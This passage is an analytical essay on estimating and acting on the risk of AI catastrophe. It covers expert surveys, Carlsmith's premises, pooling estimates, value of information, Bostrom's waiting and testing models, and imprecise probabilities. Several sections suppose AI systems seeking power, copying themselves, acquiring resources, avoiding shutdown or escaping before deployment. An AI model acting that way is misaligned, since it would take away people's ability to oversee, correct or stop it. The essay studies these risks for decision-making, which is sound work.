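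This difference can change whether developing AI seems worthwhile. If someone treats the experts' entire 12 percent as extinction, worth −9, developing AI is worth 0.88 − 1.08 = −0.2 in the example. But if 3 percent is extinction and the other 9 percent is disasters that kill about half of humanity, worth −4.5, developing AI is worth 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.405 = 0.205. If the same ratios applied to the 2026 panel, its 10 percent risk of catastrophe under rapid progress would include only about 2 percent for extinction. The panel did not publish an extinction estimate, and the ratios may have changed since 2022.

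Members of each group also differed widely from the typical answer. According to AI as Normal Technology, the middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction between 0.25 and 12 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave answers that can't be distinguished from zero on the chart.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A survey answer gives a number without the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

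| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that can plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still seems attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
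| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI that seeks power, so it excludes people who use AI as a weapon. It also includes futures in which people can't build such AI or have little reason to. Leaving out the first two premises gives the risk once people are able and eager to build it, which is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent. In the example, 5 percent is well below break-even, but 9.9 percent is just below it. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If the first two premises keep their probabilities, the risk once people are able and eager to build such AI rises above 19 percent.

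Small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises can have a large effect on the total. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points increases the total from 5 to 12 percent, while lowering each by 10 points reduces it to 1.8 percent. Few people could explain why a premise deserves 40 percent and not 50, yet differences of that size are enough to move the total across break-even.

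The method also goes wrong if someone estimates a premise's probability without assuming the earlier premises are true. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. The third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent if it is hard, and 10, 40 and 10 percent if it is easy. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's numbers. Multiplying these averages would be a mistake, because if the third premise is true, control is probably hard, which makes the next two premises more likely. Given the premises before them, those two should get 84 and 66 percent, which raises the total from 5 to 11 percent.

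Some critics think that dividing a scenario into steps makes it seem less likely than it is. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, and six steps at 80 percent each give only 26 percent. The list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. But a detailed story can make a scenario seem *more* likely. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances. For the narrower case in which people's inability to control AI causes that outcome, the median was 10 percent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two questions, so chance may explain the result, but naming a specific cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

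### Individual estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the probability of the same event by the same date, so their answers are easier to compare than most. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, gave 65 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's, a gap too large for different definitions to explain.

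Most other individual estimates are much harder to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time horizon. The same paper cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. His estimate of the overall risk may be much lower, depending on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

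The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk above 99 percent. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, so his estimate applies to the long run, not the next ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage, but claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. On this view, catastrophe is nearly certain once such AI exists, though he could still hope that nobody builds it.

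Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10 percent and calls that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that people were more likely to agree to an interview if they had something to say. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate what share of insiders are.

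### Why the disagreement persists

If people disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, discussing those arguments should bring them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI, all of them experts in the field, and half were skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Neither group moved much toward the other. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

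The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found, which both groups considered important, was an independent evaluator reporting that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether it will happen would, in expectation, close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. This question covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, so part of the gap for 2100 comes from the choice of outcome and deadline. The longer period matters in deciding whether to accept the risk if the development of advanced AI is hard to reverse. A skeptic who expects almost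 no danger before 2100 may still think that developing advanced AI would expose later generations to a large risk.

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests another reason the estimates disagree. Field found that the 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two groups, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from things like staying switched on and gaining resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

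Some people who don't know the arguments for AI risk might become more worried if they learned them. But people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so they may be unfamiliar with the arguments because they are unconcerned. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their estimates, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause of their skepticism.

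How a question asks for a probability can matter even more. In the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower.

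The odds and the examples both changed, so the test can't show which made the difference. Experts may also be less easily influenced than the public. Still, many people seem to have only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, and the format helps determine whether they answer 5 percent or almost nothing. In one version of Jones's model, the break-even probability is 1.9 percent, so an effect this large would determine whether the risk is worth accepting. The effect matters less for someone who has good reasons to put the risk at 30 percent, because those reasons don't depend on how they write the number.

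### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments like these cannot justify the estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they consider three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic and conclude that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is *induction*, which means working from similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

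*Deduction* means calculating the risk from a reliable model of how the world works. Scientists can partly do this for asteroids. They can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on future technology and politics, and nobody has an equally reliable model of those. Carlsmith's premises don't provide one, since he had to judge the probability of each premise himself.

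The only basis left for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment, which others might trust if the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is equally good except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95 percent confidence which one is better using a standard scoring method. A forecaster could therefore greatly overestimate every tiny risk without anyone noticing.

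The figure of a hundred million questions depends heavily on this setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand questions would be enough with the same scoring method. So we could find out who is good at predicting rare events in general. The problem Narayanan and Kapoor raise about induction is harder, because someone who is good at predicting rare floods and bankruptcies may still be bad at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

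They conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that work for many levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. But a company that builds dangerous AI imposes a risk on other people, so it is unclear why only those who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers.

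A reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

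This reply is right about the decision, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the evidence. They advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates, but that requires deciding which estimates to include. If the range runs from Thorstad's 1 in 5 million to Yampolskiy's 99 percent, neither developing advanced AI nor refusing to develop it is the better choice at every estimate. Somebody has to exclude some of these estimates or give them less weight, and explain why.

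## Averaging the estimates, and the value of waiting to learn more

Someone who can't settle on one estimate of the risk can average the estimates they take seriously and compare the result with the break-even probability. The right average is all they need to choose between developing advanced AI now and refusing it for good, but different kinds of average can lead to opposite decisions. If the choice can wait until people know more, no average is enough to settle it.

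### Why the spread drops out

Suppose a person thinks the risk p could have any of several values and gives each value a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At each value, developing AI is worth (1 − p)G − pL, which is the same as G − p(G + L). To find the overall expected value, we multiply this by the weight of each value and add up the results. G and L never change, so the sum is

expected value = G − m(G + L)

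where m is the weighted average, or mean, of the possible values of p. Nothing else about the weights appears in the formula. In the running example it becomes 1 − 10m.

The expected value is therefore 0.5 for a person who is sure that the risk is 5 percent, for one who thinks 0 and 10 percent are equally likely, and for one who is 95 percent sure that AI is perfectly safe and 5 percent sure that it will kill everyone. For a single choice made now, all three should choose the same option.

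Wide disagreement among experts is therefore not in itself a reason to accept or refuse the risk. It matters only if it changes the mean estimate. It often raises the mean, because a low estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. For example, if someone's best guess is 2 percent but they give a 10 percent weight to a risk of 50 percent, their mean is 6.8 percent.

The proof assumes that the gain and the loss are the same whatever the risk turns out to be. In the earlier example of weak and powerful AI, the gain rose with the risk, so using the average risk gave the wrong answer. The proof also assumes that the person is willing to assign weights, which some people refuse to do when the evidence is this thin.

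### Three averages and two verdicts

The mean in the proof belongs to one person's own weights. Published estimates come from many people, so that person first has to turn them into weights or into a single probability, which statisticians call *pooling*. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.4, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. Three common rules give these results:

| Pooling rule | Pooled risk | Expected value of developing AI |
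|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | +0.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | +0.35 |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.5% | −0.75 |

The *median* is the middle estimate, and it shows how a vote would go. If all five forecasters share the values in the example, most of them would accept the risk exactly when the median is below 10 percent. Here the median is 5 percent, and three of the five would accept. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other estimates are. If the most worried forecaster raised their estimate from 60 to 99 percent, the median would still be 5 percent.

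The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. It suits someone who thinks one of the five estimates is right but has no idea which. Suppose 0.4, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent of the balls in five urns are black, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball. The chance that it is black is the mean of those figures, 17.5 percent, which is the only fair basis for a bet.

The *geometric mean of odds* first converts each forecaster's probability to odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20 percent, for example, becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the five forecasters' odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.069, which is a probability of 6.5 percent. This rule assumes that the forecasters have comparable knowledge and each weighed the evidence a little differently.

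One argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same answer whether we pool the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean also triples, and both orders give 17 percent. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 39 percent and pooling afterwards gives 29. However, this mismatch arises only if we keep trusting all five forecasters equally. Someone who treats the estimates as rival hypotheses would trust the higher ones more after such a discovery, and would get 39 percent either way.

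Defenders of the geometric mean also point to two large empirical comparisons in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. These comparisons are good evidence for using it on questions whose answers can later be checked, but weaker evidence for using it on p(doom), where nobody has a record of correct answers.

A single forecaster can greatly change either mean. Without the 60 percent estimate, the arithmetic mean falls from 17.5 to 6.9 percent, which reverses the verdict. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low estimates. If we replace the 0.4 percent estimate with Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops from 6.5 to 0.9 percent. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for estimates of extinction, because very low answers can depend heavily on how a question is asked.

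The best way to average the estimates depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they understood the problem the same way and differed through small errors of judgment, the geometric mean would be sensible. But the concerned and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were still more than a hundredfold apart after weeks of argument, so they don't fit that description. Estimates like these look more like rival hypotheses, and at most one can be about right, which favors the arithmetic mean.

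It doesn't favor equal weights, though. If the other four forecasters share the remaining weight equally, the mean reaches 10 percent when the most worried one gets a weight of about 6 percent. Anyone who accepts the risk on these five estimates has to explain why they give that forecaster less than a 6 percent chance of being right. Someone who uses the median or drops the highest estimate as an outlier has made that judgment without defending it.

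### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a well-known essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow and also circulated it as Alex Bates, tries to show that averages exaggerate the danger. Its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, assuming someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

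The essay adapts Carlsmith's chain of premises and reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and multiplying them gives 18.7 percent. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2 percent.

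The author then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilizations. For each of the six steps, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single run could combine six different people's views. It multiplied the six answers to get one possible level of risk, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, and around 5 percent of runs gave a risk of 50 percent or more.

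Low results are common because low and high answers don't cancel out when multiplied. One very optimistic answer is enough to make a run look safe. Six steps at 60 percent each give a total of 4.7 percent. Lowering one step to 10 percent cuts the total to 0.8 percent, but raising one to 100 percent lifts it only to 7.8 percent.

The same survey supports very different figures, depending on how we summarize it:

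| Summary of the survey | Risk | Expected value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds across the runs | 1.6% | +0.84 |
| Median run | just under 3% | about +0.7 |
| Arithmetic mean across the runs | 9.65% | +0.035 |
| Arithmetic mean, keeping each person's six answers together | 17.3% | −0.73 |

The relevant figure for a choice made now is an arithmetic mean, which the essay's mechanism cannot lower. When the simulation draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however widely the answers to each step vary. This variation lowers the median and the geometric mean. The arithmetic averages for the six steps multiply to 9.7 percent, almost exactly the simulation's mean. This is less than 18.7 percent only because the 18.7 percent came from geometric averages.

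Readers of the essay raised the same problem in other ways. One noted that the risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the runs. Those runs alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6 percent. Another imagined a bet on two coins that you win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2 percent or a 98 percent chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, and the arithmetic mean is 25 percent. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, you gain $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would put your chance of winning at about 9 percent and turn the bet down.

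The comparison with aliens fails for a related reason. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilizations or none. The average is five billion, yet there is a 50 percent chance of seeing none, so the average *number* of civilizations is a poor guide to the probability of being alone. But the simulation of AI risk produces probabilities of the event we care about, and we find the overall probability by averaging them, just as averaging over the coin toss gives a 50 percent chance of being alone.

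The last row of the table shows the effect of mixing different people's answers. Respondents who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others, and mixing their answers removes that correlation. One reader illustrated this with two forecasters, one of whom gives 10 percent for every step and the other 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If we instead draw each step at random from either forecaster, the mean drops to 2.6 percent, because most runs contain several of the optimist's answers.

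The essay's author accepted that this was its biggest limitation and suggested that mixing might roughly halve the result, but did not consider that a fatal error given uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude. In the running example, a change of that size is enough to reverse the verdict, since 9.65 percent is just below break-even and 17.3 percent is well above it.

The 1.6 percent figure also depends on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7 percent when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step. The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse. One of the six steps is that nobody instructs the AGI to do something catastrophic for humanity, and the average respondent gave this only a 62.5 percent chance. The model counts the other 37.5 percent as avoiding a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but someone deciding whether to accept the risk can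 hardly count those futures as safe.

The claim about the median may still be correct, and we might well live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. But that doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because the median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the other possible worlds. If the risk is 1 percent with probability 0.8 and 50 percent with probability 0.2, the median is 1 percent, but the mean is 10.8 percent, and refusing is better.

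*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* mainly recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. It doesn't conclude that people should accept the risk. The author compared this to buying a house in an area with a 10 percent yearly risk of fire, then hearing that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50 percent risk and all the others 1 percent. It makes sense to find out who wired the house, because you would keep it only if the risk were 1 percent.

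### What it is worth to learn the risk first

Suppose the risk from AI is 1 percent with probability 0.9 and 50 percent with probability 0.1. The mean is 5.9 percent, so developing AI now is worth 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

Suppose people could learn which of the two risks is real before they choose. If it is 1 percent, they go ahead, which is worth 0.9. If it is 50 percent, going ahead would be worth −4, so they refuse and get 0. Before they learn the answer, their prospects are worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, which is 0.40 more than the 0.41 they would expect from choosing now. This difference is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

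All of this gain comes from the one case in ten where the answer changes the decision and avoids a loss of 4. If people were sure that the risk was 5.9 percent, or knew that it lay between 3 and 9 percent, they would go ahead whatever they learned, so learning more would have no value. The spread of the estimates therefore matters again if the choice can wait and some estimates lie on the other side of break-even from the average.

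Information can be just as valuable to someone who would refuse. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the mean risk is 17.5 percent, so refusing is the better choice now, with a value of 0. If people could learn who was right, they would go ahead if the risk was 0.4, 2 or 5 percent, and the expected value would be 0.45. Refusing for now while trying to learn more is therefore a much better policy than refusing for good.

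The figure of 0.40 in the first example assumes *perfect information* about the level of risk. People would know that the risk was 1 percent, though not whether they would be the unlucky ones. A real test would be less reliable. Suppose a test catches the dangerous kind of AI 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm for the safer kind 10 percent of the time, and people go ahead only if the AI passes. They then lose some good opportunities and accept some bad ones:

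| Case | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer AI passes | 0.81 | +0.9 | +0.729 |
| Dangerous AI passes | 0.02 | −4 | −0.08 |
| AI fails, people refuse | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.649 |

This is 0.24 better than going ahead without a test. So an imperfect test provides more than half the value of perfect information, as long as people actually refuse to go ahead when the AI fails it.

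### What a delay may cost

Learning takes time, and delay loses some value. If that loss is a fixed amount, waiting beats going ahead now only if the loss is below 0.40 with perfect information, or below 0.24 with the imperfect test. Both limits are large compared with the gain from successful AI, which is 1.

Most of the loss from waiting probably comes from people who die before they can benefit. Suppose the delay reduces the gain from success by a share d, while catastrophe is still worth −9. With perfect information, waiting is worth 0.81 − 0.891d, which is more than the 0.41 from going ahead at once as long as d is below about 45 percent. If 2.5 percent of the remaining gain disappears each year, a rate that matches 40 years of remaining life expectancy, the wait could last about 23 years before it became worse than going ahead at once.

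That limit is an average over people whose interests differ. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year loses nearly half of the gain in less than six years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore wait less. But he also notes that many old people care about grandchildren who could wait much longer.

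Learning can be dangerous too, if people have to build the system to study it. In the example with perfect information, building and studying the AI would be worse than simply going ahead if that step carried more than a 4 percent risk of catastrophe.

### Waiting while the risk falls

A delay can also make AI safer, even if nobody learns anything about how risky it was to begin with. Bostrom models this by extending his simple comparison of launching superintelligence now or never, where any risk up to 97 percent was worth taking. He keeps the same assumptions, adds the option of launching later, and assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year.

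Waiting another year has a cost and a benefit. About 2.5 percent of people die before the launch, but those who survive face a lower risk. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 0.025 and about 0.0007. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, which is 0.105 if it falls by 10 percent a year. The cost and the benefit are equal when the risk is

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

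People should wait until the risk drops to this level and then launch. The table combines these levels with some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

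If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are justified when the speed of progress is between these extremes.

The second column shows how much the option to wait changes the acceptable risk. If the only alternative is never to launch, a 50 percent risk is acceptable because it is far below the limit of 97 percent. But if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching at 50 percent is a mistake, because people could wait until it was 19 percent. A break-even probability that compares AI now with no AI ever is therefore too high whenever waiting would make AI safer.

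The same is true of the running example. At a 3 percent risk, developing AI now is worth 0.7. Suppose that a year of research would reduce the risk by a tenth, to 2.7 percent, and that the value of everything at stake shrinks by 2.5 percent a year. Waiting a year is then worth 0.975 × 0.73, or about 0.712, which is slightly more than developing AI now. Waiting remains the better choice until the risk falls to about 2 percent, even though the break-even risk is still 10 percent. Someone who argues that a 3 percent risk is acceptable because it is below 10 percent has shown only that developing AI now is better than never developing it.

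The waiting times are much less certain than the general pattern. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the optimal choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately. When he makes future years count 3 percent less for each year of delay, the optimal wait becomes 29 years. Other waits in the same table reach 825 years. One reader of Bostrom's post complained that it was hard to learn anything from answers ranging from zero to about a thousand years. The answers do show which facts matter, but nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling.

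Other readers objected to what the model compares. One thought it odd that the paper is motivated by 170,000 deaths a day but doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary biotechnology will lengthen lives. That chance matters because people who live longer are less likely to die while waiting for safer AI. The paper does explore the possibility in variations of the model. In one, Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face today in a ten-year wait. In reply to another reader, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

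### Testing before the launch

The timing model assumes that everyone knows the initial risk. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further model, which begins when AGI exists but nobody has deployed it. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research reduces it, quickly at first and then more slowly. People run a test each time the research has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk.

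A system that currently has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of failing the test. After each result, people revise the probabilities of the seven starting risks with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. They then decide whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom's calculation finds the best decision for every possible record of passes and failures by working backwards from the end of the period.

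We can see what the tests contribute by using the values of the running example instead of his. The mean of the seven starting risks is 50 percent, so launching at once would be worth −4. Suppose the system then passes three tests in a row:

| Stage | Mean risk from research alone | Mean risk after passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| First test | 40% | 24% |
| Second test | 32% | 13% |
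| Third test | 26% | 8.5% |

Research alone leaves the risk far above break-even. After three passed tests, the mean estimate falls below 10 percent and launching becomes better than refusing. Failing the first test would raise the mean from 40 to 64 percent. The chance of three straight passes is about 43 percent, so people would often have reason to hold back after testing.

This calculation assumes that every test gives new evidence. If the second and third tests shared the blind spots of the first, and a system that passed once was certain to pass again, three passes would leave the mean risk at 15 percent, and the verdict in the example would still be to refuse. A long record of passed tests can therefore mislead people unless the tests look for different problems. Bostrom expects even good tests to be better at identifying clearly terrible systems than at telling a 10 percent risk from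 a 20 percent one, which is often the distinction needed to decide whether to accept the risk.

With his own values, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two, and later if the starting risk was high. The tests improve the expected result in every scenario he considers, sometimes because people launch earlier and sometimes because they launch at a lower risk. But he stresses that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change what they do, so the tests add nothing to the decision of a company that would launch after any result.

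### Whether the answer would come in time

The examples so far assume that waiting produces useful information. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gives a reason to doubt this, since even one of the best questions it found would be expected to bring the two groups only about 1 percentage point closer. A person with an estimate of 5.9 percent who expects to move to 4.9 or 6.9 should go ahead in both cases, so the information has no value for the decision. It could be valuable to someone at 9.5 percent, because a move of the same size could change that person's decision.

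More informative evidence may become available, but only once researchers have the system itself. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Bostrom expects rapid progress for perhaps weeks to months once they can examine the actual system, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. After that, he expects most of the easier problems to have been solved. He therefore favors a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before deployment.

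The argument for pausing late is stronger than the argument for moving fast until then. A pause is most useful when people can learn the most from it, which is plausibly after the system exists. Moving fast is a good idea only if the system is safe to build and store and its owners will actually pause. In his model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch. If an undeployed system could escape or copy itself, some of the risk would come before testing.

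Some useful research may also be possible earlier. The simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* suggests that the most informative step to investigate is whether an AI that seeks power could disempower nearly everyone. The probability given to this step was usually low in low-risk runs and high in high-risk runs. But these probabilities were opinions, so the simulation shows which disagreement affects the risk estimate most, not whether research could resolve it.

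### Pauses that backfire

Even if waiting is worthwhile, supporting a particular pause can be a mistake. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or require surveillance that outlasts it.

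The running example can include this danger. Suppose a pause that works brings perfect information and is worth 0.81, while one that backfires brings no information and leads to a rushed launch with a 15 percent risk, which is worth −0.5. Going ahead now is worth 0.41, so pausing is better if its chance of backfiring is below about 31 percent. With the imperfect test, which is worth 0.65, the limit is about 21 percent. Both limits would be lower if the delay itself reduced the value of pausing.

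Opponents of a pause therefore need to show that the ways it might fail are likely enough to make it a bad idea, not just possible. Supporters need to show that the information would be valuable and give good reason to expect a pause to produce it.

How long a pause can last, and how risky it is, depends on who pauses. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety work, which requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of research on a finished system, but not for the 9.4 years that his timing model recommends when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Governments would have to agree to a wait that long and check that nobody was cheating, and he thinks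 an international ban is the kind of pause most at risk of becoming permanent.

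## Deciding from a range of probabilities

Averaging the estimates requires weighting them, and some people think nobody has good enough evidence to choose the weights. In the earlier example, the five forecasters' estimates run from 0.4 to 60 percent, and the verdict depends on how much weight the most worried one gets. Instead of guessing that weight, a person can keep the whole range and look for a way to decide that doesn't require a single probability.

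### Why someone might decline to give one number

An *imprecise probability* is a degree of belief expressed as a range or set of probabilities. The main argument for using them is that the evidence is often too thin to single out one figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of the world warming by more than four degrees by 2080 at 75 percent, and who would struggle to explain what is wrong with 74.97 percent. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and nobody can calculate how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

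A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, we should give heads a probability of 50 percent. We might also say 50 percent for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but only because we have no reason to favor either side. With imprecise probabilities, we can instead give the bent coin a range from 0 to 100 percent.

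Many people care about this difference when they bet. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. People seem to be avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know.

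Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two coins' 50 percent figures differ in how far new evidence would move them, since one more toss tells us little about the familiar coin and much more about the bent one. Some explain the preference in the marble example as a habit of suspicion, because a person who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it. Although these replies don't show that preferring known odds is a mistake, the preferences in the two examples don't show that people *must* have imprecise probabilities. The argument therefore gives stronger support for allowing people to use a range than for requiring them to.

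Being undecided is also different from being indifferent. A person who is sure that the risk from AI is 10 percent is indifferent in the running example, and would go ahead if success were worth 1.01 instead of 1. A person whose range runs from 0.4 to 60 percent would still be undecided after that increase.

### Credal sets

Such a person's *credal set* is the set of probability distributions they have not ruled out. In the running example, each distribution is described by one number, the probability of catastrophe, so we can write the set as a range. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee whose members each have a precise estimate. The person believes only what all the members agree on. Here they agree that the risk is below 70 percent, but not that it is below 10 percent.

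A credal set is easy to confuse with a distribution over probabilities, which gives each possible probability a weight. Someone who gives each of the five forecasters a 20 percent chance of being right has a distribution with a mean of 17.5 percent. A credal set containing the same five estimates has no mean, because it doesn't assign them weights.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. If one of the numbers in the range is correct but we don't know which, we should have some degree of confidence in each, and averaging them accordingly gives a single probability. The usual reply is that when the evidence is too poor to support any one number, the right response is the whole range, and the numbers in it are not competing guesses at the correct one.

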